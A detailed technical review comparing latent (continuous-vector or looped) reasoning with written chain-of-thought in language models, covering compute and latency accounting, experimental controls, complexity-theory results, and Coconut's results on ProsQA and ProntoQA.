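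Long contexts have the opposite effect. Each user has a separate KV cache that the GPU has to read on every pass, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per user. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) estimates that these reads keep decoding memory-bound at every batch size in two looped models, unless the context is shorter than about 200 tokens. *InfuseLoop* measured both effects. Its looped models fell further behind an ordinary model in throughput as batches grew, and caught up somewhat as contexts lengthened. GSM8K questions are short, so batch size should matter a lot for them.

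Token savings also overstate time savings. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), models that aimed for half the usual length of written reasoning ran only 1.22 to 1.43 times as fast at a batch size of 16. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a production recommendation system, compares written and latent reasoning on 1,000 samples with identical hardware. Latent reasoning cut the output from 2,840 tokens per sample to 122, a factor of 23, but inference was only about 3.5 times as fast.

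### Xu and Sato's case for comparing steps with loops

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, treat one written step as equal to one loop, even though a loop over a long sequence does far more arithmetic. They accept that this may look unfair on raw computation but defend it on latency. A written step needs little arithmetic because the model reuses its KV cache, but reading that cache leaves the processor underused. A loop recomputes the whole sequence, which takes more arithmetic but uses the processor better. They conclude that the two take about the same time.

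The timings of single-user runs mostly support this. In the LLoCoT measurements, written reasoning took 81.5 passes and 2.47 seconds, while LLoCoT took 2 passes over 64 positions and 0.06 seconds, so both took about 30 ms per pass. In the LOTUS measurements, a pass over one position took about 15 ms, and a pass over 150 positions took about 19 ms if there were seven passes or 22 ms if there were six.

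These runs are weaker evidence for Xu and Sato's explanation. LLoCoT has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 3.4 GB at 16 bits each, and the H100 GPU in these tests can read more than 3,000 GB per second. Fetching the weights should therefore take about 1 ms. Something else must account for most of the 30 ms, probably the software overhead of launching each operation. A well-optimized server would remove much of that overhead, and the times per pass might then no longer match.

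Applying the argument to Xu and Sato's own theorems raises another difficulty. The theorems represent a problem as a graph of operations and show that written reasoning can solve it in steps proportional to the number of operations, while latent reasoning needs iterations proportional only to the graph's depth. But the latent model in their construction may need many more parameters, by a factor that grows with the number of operations. A memory-bound pass takes about as long as reading the weights, so if the latent model is 100 times larger, each pass takes about 100 times as long. Longer inputs cause a similar difficulty, because a loop over 10,000 positions does far more arithmetic than the processor can complete while waiting for memory.

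Counting one model's written steps and the other's latent loops is therefore a reasonable way to compare how much dependent computation they can do. It also gives an estimate of waiting time if the models are the same size, the problems are short and there is one user. It is a poor measure of how much total compute each model uses.

### What each control isolates

Even when two models use exactly the same compute, it can be unclear why one did better. Coconut differs from a model that answers directly in at least four ways: it has extra positions, runs extra sequential passes, learns from written solutions in stages, and uses vectors to carry information from one pass to the next. Control experiments remove some of these differences.

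The simplest baseline is a model trained only on questions and answers, with no chain-of-thought. The gap between it and a latent model measures the combined effect of the four differences. If there is no gap, the task probably doesn't need intermediate reasoning and can't be used to tell which kind is better.

Pause tokens add positions without adding depth. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which filler tokens helped on problems that a model can solve largely in parallel, but the tokens didn't extend what the model could compute the way written steps do. If a latent model does no better than one with pause tokens, its gains may come only from the extra positions.

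Another control keeps the curriculum but removes the continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues adapted their staged training from a method that deletes written steps one at a time without replacing them. If that method works as well as Coconut, the benefit comes from seeing written solutions during training, not from the continuous thoughts. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) applies the same logic to a curriculum of increasingly hard problems. One control follows the schedule without continuous thoughts, and another uses continuous thoughts but trains on the hardest problems from the start.

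Pause-as-thought removes only Coconut's feedback, but doing so also reduces serial computation. The model can process six placeholders together in one pass, while six fed-back thoughts take six. If Coconut beats this control, the reason could be the information in its vectors or the extra serial computation, which *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* treats as a rival explanation.

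In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) add a control for the training schedule by training a version of Coconut that keeps the feedback but draws examples from other stages of the curriculum with probability 0.3. If its hidden states differ from ordinary Coconut's, the feedback can't be the cause of the difference.

Limiting written reasoning to as many tokens as the latent model has thoughts helps separate the effect of sequential depth from the effect of what each step carries forward. Both models then run the same number of sequential passes, but the written baseline carries forward a token from each pass instead of a vector. This baseline has to be trained on short solutions, because cutting off longer ones partway through would only show that unfinished reasoning performs badly.

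Ordinary written reasoning often contains many unnecessary words, so a latent method that uses a fifth as many steps may just be leaving those out. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that GPT-4o used an average of 266 tokens on GSM8K problems by default and 190 when told to be concise. It estimated that 24 could in theory achieve the same accuracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 195, 148 and 27. The theoretical minimum assumes that the model uses exactly as many tokens as each question requires, which no practical method does.

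In Kuzina and colleagues' tests, a model trained on full sentences took 75.2 passes to reach and write the answer, compared with 31.6 for one trained on equations alone, so the choice of text more than doubled the number of passes in the written baseline. The solutions in the LOTUS comparison contain only equations and are about 25 tokens long, which is already close to the minimum, though for a different model.

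The opposite problem is a model that never reaches its answer, as small reasoning models often repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. Sukthanker and Cameron used budget forcing, which ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit so that the model has room to answer. This raised an unlooped 0.8B model from 44% to 54%, above the 48% that the looped version scored without budget forcing. With budget forcing on both models, the looped one led again, by 57% to 55% at equal FLOPs. Applying it to only one model would have distorted the measured benefit of looping.

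The last control samples several written solutions and takes the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. *Dynamic K-Head* (2026) notes that this multiplies the compute needed for written reasoning, but a latent model that does many times the arithmetic of one written solution already uses that much compute. By the worked count above, LOTUS uses as many FLOPs on one question as about 26 complete written solutions, so at equal FLOPs it should be compared with a written model that votes over 26 attempts. The LOTUS experiments use one greedy answer per question, taking the most likely token each time, so they compare waiting times well but don't test whether the extra arithmetic would be better used for voting.

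### A protocol

Sukthanker and Cameron's design for testing loops comes close to a full protocol, and most of it carries over to other kinds of latent reasoning. Each looped model L has a twin U that trains on the same batches, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but without the loop. They then calculate two differences in accuracy:

Δ_param = Acc(L) − Acc(U)

Δ_FLOP = Acc(L) − max Acc(e), over all unlooped runs e with cost(e) ≤ cost(L)

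The unlooped runs include the twin at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times its usual token budget, and a larger model where one is available. A loop is worth having only if both differences are positive, and in the experiments only the smallest model's loop met this standard. A study of latent reasoning could add a third difference for waiting time if it states the batch size.

Latent and written reasoning should each be tested at several compute budgets, because results from a single budget can mislead. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut on GSM8K with between 6 and 21 latent steps. Accuracy was 32.65% at both ends of the range and stayed within 1.4 points of that in between, while the speedup over written reasoning fell from 3.14× to 1.38×. Testing only 21 steps would make Coconut look barely worth using, and testing only 6 would hide that more steps didn't help.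 *Dynamic K-Head* also found that accuracy didn't rise steadily with the number of latent steps.

A fair comparison should show accuracy and speed on the same plot. In the latency test of *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, CODI kept 94% of the written model's accuracy at twice the speed, and PCCoT kept 91% at 3.9 times the speed. Which is better depends on how much accuracy a user would give up to save time.

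The written baseline should also get as much tuning as the latent method, with the same development data and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. *Tyler* (2026) does part of this by tuning baselines that have no recommended settings on the same development data as its own method. For LOTUS, equal treatment would mean training the written model for another 30 epochs too. The extra training might not improve the written model, but without that test nobody can tell how much of LOTUS's performance comes from longer training.

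Repeated runs with different random seeds show how much of a gap could be luck. *Tyler* reports a single run with one fixed seed, which prevents the researchers from picking the best of several runs but doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. That variation can be large. At 1 billion parameters, GSM8K accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three seeds for LOTUS and 4.7 points for one of its variants.

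A finding of no difference also needs checking, since the test may have been too weak to detect one. Sukthanker and Cameron estimated from the gap between their 4B and 9B models that a loop would have to add about 2.5 points to justify its compute. The 95% interval around the 4B loop's measured effect was ±1.1 points, so the test would have detected a gain of that size.

Researchers should read the hidden states and test their causal effects on the same checkpoints that produced the accuracy scores. Models from two training runs can reach the same accuracy but depend on their latent thoughts in different ways, so a readable thought in one and a causal effect in the other can't be combined as evidence about either. Aswal and colleagues trained Coconut, CODI and the controls, then decoded the thoughts, removed them and swapped hidden states between questions in the same models. Coconut did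 just as well on ProsQA without its thoughts, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. So even for a single method, evidence that the thoughts matter on one task may not hold on another.

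## What does theory predict about each way of reasoning?

Before anyone trains a model, complexity theory can show how many steps a problem takes. Its results describe what a model could do with the best possible weights, which training may never find. They favour latent reasoning for problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel, and written reasoning for problems that need random choices or exact values.

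### Size and depth

Xu and Sato describe a problem as a computation graph. Each node is an operation, with an arrow to every operation that uses its result. The size of the graph is roughly the number of operations. Its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each one needs the result of the one before.

Take the sum of 3, 5, 2, 7, 1, 4, 6 and 8, added in pairs:

- Round 1: 3 + 5 = 8, 2 + 7 = 9, 1 + 4 = 5, 6 + 8 = 14
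- Round 2: 8 + 9 = 17, 5 + 14 = 19
- Round 3: 17 + 19 = 36

Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, but they can be done in three rounds because the additions within a round don't depend on each other. A model that writes one result per step takes seven steps. A latent model can hold several results in its hidden states, so it can do each round in one iteration and finish in three. With 1,024 numbers, the first model would take 1,023 steps and the latent model 10 iterations.

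Xu and Sato prove that this works in general, with written steps proportional to the graph's size and latent iterations proportional to its depth.

The saving depends on the shape of the graph. John's grass-cutting problem has four operations, each needing the result of the one before, so its size and depth are equal. Beth's cookie problem also has equal size and depth. For GSM8K problems like these, the theorem gives latent reasoning no advantage in the number of steps. ProsQA problems branch, so latent reasoning could save more steps on them.

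Both results give a number of steps that is enough, but fewer might also work. Addition is a poor test of reasoning steps. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a fixed-depth transformer can in principle even multiply long numbers with no written steps, although real models struggle to learn this.

### What written reasoning can't do in a few steps

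Xu and Sato use Boolean circuits to prove that written reasoning sometimes needs more steps than latent reasoning. These circuits are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. The class TCᵏ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n, the length of the input. If n is 1,024, log₂ n is 10, so the depth is a constant times 10 for TC¹ circuits and a constant times 100 for TC² circuits. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed depth, and one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰.

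Latent reasoning with (log n)ᵏ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. If TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which Xu and Sato have to assume, then latent reasoning can solve some problems that written reasoning cannot solve in the same number of steps.

Written reasoning falls one level short because there are so few short texts. With a vocabulary of two tokens, ten written steps can produce only 1,024 different texts. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written, so the ten steps don't let the model compute anything the circuit couldn't. A hidden state of many numbers has far too many possible values for a shallow circuit to check them all.

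The gap is about speed. Given polynomially many steps, written reasoning can also solve every problem in these classes.

Xu and Sato tested the prediction on four tasks: composing 64 permutations, deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and finding the edit distance between two strings. All their latent models were looped transformers, because Coconut was harder to train. For written reasoning, they tried two ways of shortening the steps and reported the better result. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

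| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

With eight steps each, the looped model performs much better than the chain-of-thought model on every task. With 64 steps, the chain-of-thought model performs better on connectivity and edit distance.

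If a looped model and a model that writes its chain of thought have the same number of layers and the same width, the looped one uses about four times the FLOPs on the permutation task, but takes about a fifth of the sequential steps. It processes 64 positions in each of six loops, or 384 in total. The other model reads 64 positions and writes 32 tokens, so it processes 96.

### Approximate counting

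Xu and Sato also prove a result in the other direction. It involves counting how many settings of the variables make a formula true, where the formula joins several conditions with "or" and each condition has a form like "a and b and not c". With 30 variables, there are about a billion settings. A well-known randomized algorithm quickly estimates the count to within any chosen percentage, with high probability. Xu and Sato note that no comparably fast deterministic algorithm with the same accuracy is known.

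A model that samples its written tokens can run such an algorithm, because each token is a random choice that later steps can use. Latent reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, is deterministic until the model produces part of its answer. Xu and Sato assume that some of these problems have no efficient deterministic algorithm. If they are right, latent reasoning can't match the written model on all of them.

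That assumption is open to doubt. Complexity theorists have long expected that efficient deterministic algorithms can replace efficient randomized ones. If they are right, the separation disappears. The advantage also comes from the randomness rather than the text. FLaRe starts its latent reasoning from random noise, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The result may still matter in practice, since the known algorithms are randomized. In one experiment, models had to colour a graph at random so that linked nodes had different colours. The model using written chain-of-thought came closer to producing all valid colourings equally often, while the looped model concentrated on a smaller set.

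### Searching many paths at once

The idea that a continuous thought can hold several paths at once has a precise version. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, chose weights by hand for a two-layer transformer that solves graph reachability, the abstract form of ProsQA. Each continuous thought stores every node reached so far from the starting node:

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c

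Here V_c is the set of nodes within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The embeddings are orthogonal, so the model can check for one node without interference from the rest.

In the problem about Tom, the thoughts would contain:

- Start: Tom, with a weight of 1.
- Thought 1: Tom, terpus and dumpus, each with a weight of 0.58.
- Thought 2: these three plus fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, each at 0.38.
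- Thought 3: these seven plus yerpus and lempus, each at 0.33.

The model then compares the two candidates. Lempus has a weight of 0.33 and scrompus has 0, so the answer is lempus.

The model produces each new thought in one pass. The first layer copies the two ends of each link into one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the links that start from nodes it contains and adds the nodes they lead to. A little attention always goes to other links, so a final step deletes every node with a weight below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal.

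The number of continuous thoughts required is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, which is less than the number of nodes n. For written reasoning, the best result that Zhu and colleagues cite takes on the order of n² steps. For example, a written search in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) visits up to n nodes, and at each visit it writes an entry for each of the n nodes, recording whether that node is waiting for a visit. For a graph with 23 nodes, the ProsQA average, that is up to about 529 entries, compared with at most 22 continuous thoughts.

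But written reasoning may not need n² steps. Zhu and colleagues leave open how many it needs. Amiri and colleagues answer this for transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head looks at exactly one position. The written text must grow at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of nodes, and a breadth-first search of about that length is enough. With 36 links and 23 nodes, this is about 163, ignoring constant factors, which is less than a third of n² (529). The saving disappears in dense graphs, where the number of links is itself close to n².

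Even this minimum doesn't prove that written reasoning is slower in real models. Their attention can draw on many positions at once, which the superposition construction relies on and hard attention rules out. A model that reasons in writing also doesn't need to search if it can already pick the correct next step. It can write out the route, which averages under four steps in ProsQA.

Looped transformers could in theory be faster than both. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a one-layer construction in which each loop roughly doubles the length of the paths computed so far. Once it has computed every path of up to four links, the next loop joins them in pairs to make paths of up to eight. A path of 1,000 links would take about ten loops, whereas the superposition construction would need 1,000 thoughts.

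In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for ordinary layers. They show that d layers are enough for any graph with up to 2^((d − 20)/2) nodes, so 30 layers are enough for a typical ProsQA graph and 40 are enough for a graph of 1,024 nodes.

Trained models may not learn the doubling trick. The looped model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), trained on paths of up to five links, needed about as many iterations as there were links. With enough iterations it also solved paths of eight links perfectly, but at ten links it did no better than chance.

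### How small errors grow

In theory, written reasoning is better suited to arithmetic, which requires exact values, because choosing a token discards small errors that a hidden state carries forward. Zou, Xiong and Liu express this difference mathematically in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*.

Noise that enters after the last layer and is too small to change any token provably has no effect on a written chain-of-thought. This is true almost by definition. The result doesn't cover noise inside the layers, which also changes the keys and values that later positions read. Choosing a token doesn't reset those.

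For latent reasoning, they give a formula for the average squared error after M steps:

average ‖error‖² = (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²) × dσ²

The hidden state has d numbers, and each step adds noise with variance σ² to every one of them. L is the most that one step can stretch the difference between two hidden states. If L is exactly 1, the fraction is replaced by M. The last factor, dσ², is the squared error that a single step adds, so the fraction shows how many times larger the total becomes:

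| L | After 6 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 10.2 | 211 |
| 1.5 | 103 | 8.8 million |

Everything depends on L. Below 1, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total levels off. Above 1, it grows exponentially.

The formula should give an upper bound instead of an equality, because L describes the worst case and the proof shows only that the error is at most this large. A model could also learn to remove errors from its hidden states. The superposition construction does this with its threshold, which deletes small errors after every thought without writing a token. So a continuous state doesn't have to carry errors forward, though in a trained model it might.

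### The Symbolic Index

Zou and colleagues use these ideas to explain why Coconut did better than written reasoning on ProsQA and worse on GSM8K. They define the Symbolic Index, I, as the probability of the model's most likely token. A high index should make reasoning precise, and a low one should help the model explore.

The argument for precision is that a high index guarantees a gap between the scores of the top two tokens, so a little noise can't change their order. The gap is at least log(I / (1 − I)), where I is the index. This bound is 4.6 when I is 0.99 and 0.4 when I is 0.6. When I is below 0.5, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no gap, but the gap may still be large. For example, if one token has a probability of 40% and 600 others have 0.1% each, the gap is 6.0.

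For exploration, they measure how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the B valid next steps, using a standard measure called KL divergence. Their appendix proves that this distance is at least:

−log B − (1/B) [log I + (B − 1) log((1 − I) / (B − 1))]

With four options, the minimum distance is 0 when I is 0.25, 0.43 when I is 0.7, and 2.89 when I is 0.99. The main text of the paper prints a different formula, which gives 0.446 for I = 0.7. That can't be the minimum, because probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a distance of only 0.430. Both formulas give larger values as the model becomes more certain, so the error doesn't affect the general conclusion.

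The larger problem is that the theorem bears on reasoning only if exploring well means treating all valid steps equally. Without that assumption, it shows only that a model which strongly prefers one option is far from treating all options equally, which is unsurprising. The assumption fails at terpus, where a good planner should prefer brimpus to lorpus because lorpus does not lead to the answer.

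Zou and colleagues also assume that written reasoning has a high index, on the grounds that models learn it from fixed solutions. They acknowledge that a model reasoning in writing can still be uncertain and can explore by sampling several solutions, but their analysis covers only one chain at a time.

The experiments do little to settle the question. The index plots come from one GSM8K problem, where Coconut's index was between 0.2 and 0.5, and one ProsQA problem, where it stayed below 0.6. In a separate test with added noise, the written model's accuracy held steady at first and then dropped sharply, while the latent model's declined from the start. But the written model's noise was added just before the choice of token, which could remove it, while the latent model's was added to the hidden state that became the next input. A fairer test would add the same noise inside the layers of both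 models.

### Width, arithmetic and training

Step counts also leave out how large a hidden state the constructions need. For the embeddings to be perpendicular, a hidden state needs at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens, and the superposition construction uses three sections of that size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that would be over 150,000 numbers, but the hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768. Zhu and colleagues suggest that nearly perpendicular embeddings could fit into a smaller space.

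However, overlapping embeddings would interfere with one another, and each node's weight shrinks as a thought includes more nodes. The weight is 0.33 with nine nodes but only 0.01 with 10,000, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise. For this reason, *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calculates the limit on the information in a hidden state from the number of reliable bits in each number, which may be far fewer than the computer stores.

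Xu and Sato's results rest on similar assumptions. They allow a different model for each input length, and their match with TCᵏ requires numerical precision that grows with log n. At fixed precision, latent reasoning can solve only the problems in a weaker class, whose circuits have no majority gates.

The size-and-depth theorem doesn't guarantee that latent reasoning does less arithmetic, either. Suppose a model needs P parameters to do one addition. Written reasoning can add the eight numbers by running a P-parameter model for seven steps, for a total of 7P parameter uses. The latent construction may need 7P parameters to do the additions side by side, and it runs them three times, for a total of 21P. In general, the theorem allows the latent model to multiply the amount of arithmetic by the depth of the graph, even before counting the extra positions that a looped model processes.

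Training may not find these weights. Zou and colleagues claim to prove that latent reasoning has to be trained in stages. They construct an example in which all the training data follow a shortcut, and show that the model learns it. This shows that training without stages can fail, but not that it must. CODI learns without stages by using distillation.

In the superposition mechanism, a thought attends to links that start from nodes it already contains. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies how training affects the strength of this attention, called μ. If μ is close to zero, the model doesn't search. If μ is very large, the model puts nearly all its weight on the nodes with the most incoming links. In Tom's third thought, brimpus and lorpus would leave lempus with almost no weight, because both terpus and gerpus lead to them.

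Under mild conditions, μ rises during training and then levels off, unless the correct next node has the most incoming links. With a moderate μ, the model keeps considering several candidates, even though the training data include only one correct path per problem.

The proof assumes that much of the mechanism already works: the first layer copies the links correctly, and the previous thought is a correct superposition. It also assumes a simpler, linear form of attention. In an experiment with a two-layer transformer, a measured stand-in for μ did level off after about 125 epochs, and the trained model solved 96.2% of the test problems.

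That model was trained from scratch. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) found signs of superposition only in models trained this way, not in pretrained models that they fine-tuned. They also found that width mattered more than depth, as one might expect from a construction that needs only two layers but very large hidden states. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with 2 layers and 768 numbers per hidden state scored 96.0%, and the one with 12 layers and 320 numbers scored 72.4%. When they limited hidden states to 64 numbers, going from 2 layers to 12 raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%.

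## Does latent reasoning win on graph search and logic?

Latent reasoning's best-known win is on ProsQA, where Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points with far fewer forward passes. Other researchers have reproduced the gap, but the continuous thoughts explain very little of it. Small models trained from scratch provide better evidence that hidden vectors can carry out a search.

### Coconut against its baselines

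Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 17,886 ProsQA problems and tested it on 500. For ProntoQA, which asks whether a statement is true or false, they used 9,000 training problems and 800 test problems. They replaced each written step with one continuous thought, up to six. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the average number of tokens generated, including the answer and any continuous thoughts.

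| Method | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens | ProntoQA accuracy | ProntoQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 77.5 ± 1.9 | 49.4 | 98.8 ± 0.8 | 92.5 |
| Direct answer | 76.7 ± 1.0 | 8.2 | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 75.9 ± 0.7 | 8.2 | 77.7 ± 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Coconut | 97.0 ± 0.3 | 14.2 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 9.0 |
| Coconut, no curriculum | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 14.2 | 52.4 ± 0.4 | 9.0 |
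| Curriculum, no thoughts | 95.5 ± 1.1 | 8.2 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Pause-as-thought | 96.6 ± 0.8 | 8.2 | 100.0 ± 0.1 | 3.0 |
| iCoT | 98.2 ± 0.3 | 8.2 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 3.0 |

Coconut was also faster than written reasoning. Processing one question at a time on an A100 GPU, it took 0.15 seconds per ProsQA problem, compared with 0.47 seconds for written reasoning. On ProntoQA, Coconut took 0.11 seconds and written reasoning took 0.85.

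Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, repeated the experiment with the original settings. On ProsQA they got 96.3% for Coconut and 77.7% for written reasoning, reproducing the gap. On ProntoQA they got 99.9% for Coconut and 100.0% for written reasoning. ProntoQA is too easy to separate the two methods, since even direct answers are right 94% of the time.

The written chain-of-thought baseline is oddly weak on ProsQA. It generates about 41 more tokens than the direct model but is less than one percentage point more accurate. Hao and colleagues found that it invented links and often followed valid routes to the wrong destination.

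The training data probably contribute to this. Each written solution in ProsQA gives only a correct route. To imitate the one for Tom, the model has to pick brimpus over three other options before it has written anything about where they lead. None of the solutions reaches a dead end and backs up, so the model also has no example of how to recover. A model trained to write out a search, or to work backwards from the two options, might do much better, but Hao and colleagues didn't train one.

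### The curriculum explains most of the gain

In Coconut's own controls on ProsQA, the staged curriculum alone accounts for nearly 19 points of the 20-point lead over the direct model. A model trained with the curriculum but without continuous thoughts reaches 95.5% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for answering directly. Continuous thoughts don't improve accuracy without the curriculum (76.1%).

Pause-as-thought, which uses fixed placeholders, scores 96.6%. Coconut's remaining lead of 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500, is smaller than the variation between runs. On ProntoQA, both controls score slightly higher than Coconut.

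iCoT, the step-deleting method on which Hao and colleagues based their curriculum, scores 98.2% on ProsQA, the best result in the table, and its planning budget is zero.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tasks, since the variants without continuous thoughts also do well. But they attribute Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA to a search within the continuous thoughts. A model without these thoughts scores 95.5%, so the search isn't needed to explain most of the gap.

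It is less clear what the curriculum teaches. The written model and the curriculum models learn from the same solutions, but only the curriculum models have to predict the later steps without seeing the earlier ones. That may force them to look ahead, which the written model does badly.

### Removing the thoughts from a trained model

The controls above are separate models, so Coconut may still rely on its thoughts even if the controls learned another way to solve the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by training Coconut models and then deleting the thoughts at test time. They used GPT-2 and three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models.

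| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Accuracy never fell by more than one point. This test is somewhat lenient, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, so the model couldn't fail by writing something else. They also trained each model only once. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) quotes a lower figure from the same study for GPT-2 without thoughts, 96.6%, which is still 11 points above written reasoning. The lenient scoring doesn't explain the result, because Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model also did just as well without its thoughts under stricter scoring. They evidently counted invalid answers as wrong,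 since GPT-2 without any training on the task got only 2.4%.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also examined what the thoughts contain by multiplying the hidden state at each reasoning position by the output matrix. They compared the probabilities of four groups of names: the correct next step, other neighbours of the current node, the final answer, and everything else. In the model that writes its reasoning, the correct next step was most probable at first and the final answer took over at the end, as expected of a model that follows the route. In Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start, before the first thought. Coconut seems to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it through the thoughts.

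ProntoQA gave a similar result. Before the first thought, the Coconut model already put about 93% of its probability on the correct label, "True" or "False". That share dropped to about 60% during the thoughts and recovered afterwards.

The thoughts may still matter in a few cases. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the model got 17 of the 500 ProsQA test problems right with its thoughts and wrong without them. On those problems, the final answer had only 25–35% of the probability during the thoughts.

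Other latent methods also do well on ProsQA without their latent steps. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the number of latent steps in four methods. Accuracy on ProsQA barely changed for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, even with no latent steps. The fourth method, CoLaR, trains each latent vector to match an average of several written tokens. Its accuracy fell to roughly the 50% expected from guessing when its latent steps were removed.

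They also added noise to the last latent vector, with a magnitude far larger than the vector's. On ProsQA, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Coconut's accuracy stayed at 99.4%, while CoLaR's fell from 98.2% to 60.9%. So a latent method can learn to depend on its vectors for this task, but CoLaR didn't score higher than Coconut by doing so.

### Small models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a very different result when they trained small transformers from random weights on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent thoughts and 13.8% without them.

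A score of 13.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options, so the model must usually have produced something other than the two options. The training may explain this, because it teaches the model to name the first node on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on. A model without its thoughts may therefore name an early node instead of the answer. The 81-point drop thus overstates how much the thoughts contribute to choosing between the options, but it clearly shows that the model uses them.

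How much deeper models rely on their thoughts is uncertain. In the single runs that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report first, a 12-layer model also collapsed without its thoughts, from 91.2% to 34.1%, and they conclude that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts. Their averages over three runs point the other way:

| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 65.1 |
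| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 17.3 |

The 12-layer difference varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 26.8 points) that the true difference could be anywhere from zero to very large. Still, the natural reading is that models with two layers can't follow a route of three or four links in one pass, while models with eight or more sometimes can. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so depth might be one reason the fine-tuned models didn't need their thoughts. Depth can't be the only reason, because fine-tuned GPT-2 does far better without thoughts than the 12-layer models trained from scratch. Pretraining and the different curriculum could both contribute.

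Latent thoughts can help small models more than written steps do. Zhu and colleagues, who used a hand-built construction to show that two layers are enough in theory, also trained a two-layer model on ProsQA problems with routes of three or four links. Coconut was nearly perfect, while written reasoning and direct answers both got about 75%. A 12-layer model with written reasoning reached 83%.

*Learn Your Own Thoughts* uses a harder test. Each problem has two separate, identically shaped trees of 20 nodes each. The correct option is in the same tree as the starting node, and the wrong option is at the matching place in the other tree. Both options have the same depth and number of links, so a model can't choose between them from their surroundings. The routes are also longer, with 3 to 16 links and an average of 8.3. All the models had two layers.

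| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48.3 |
| Direct answer, with a curriculum of harder problems | 49.0 |
| Continuous thoughts, no curriculum | 47.8 |
| Written shortest path | 63.5 |
| Coconut, fixed schedule | 97.6 |
| Coconut, advancing when accurate | 99.9 |
| Continuous thoughts learned from answers alone | 99.9 |

Here, unlike on ProsQA, the curriculum without thoughts is useless. The thoughts carry the solution from step to step. When the researchers replaced the early thoughts with noise and let the model compute the rest from them, accuracy collapsed, but then restoring the original last thought brought it back to about 99%.

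This is also close to a fair comparison of sequential steps. The model trained only on answers uses one fewer latent thought than the route has links, while a written path needs at least one token per node. The model that wrote out its path therefore had at least as many forward passes, but it scored 36 points lower.

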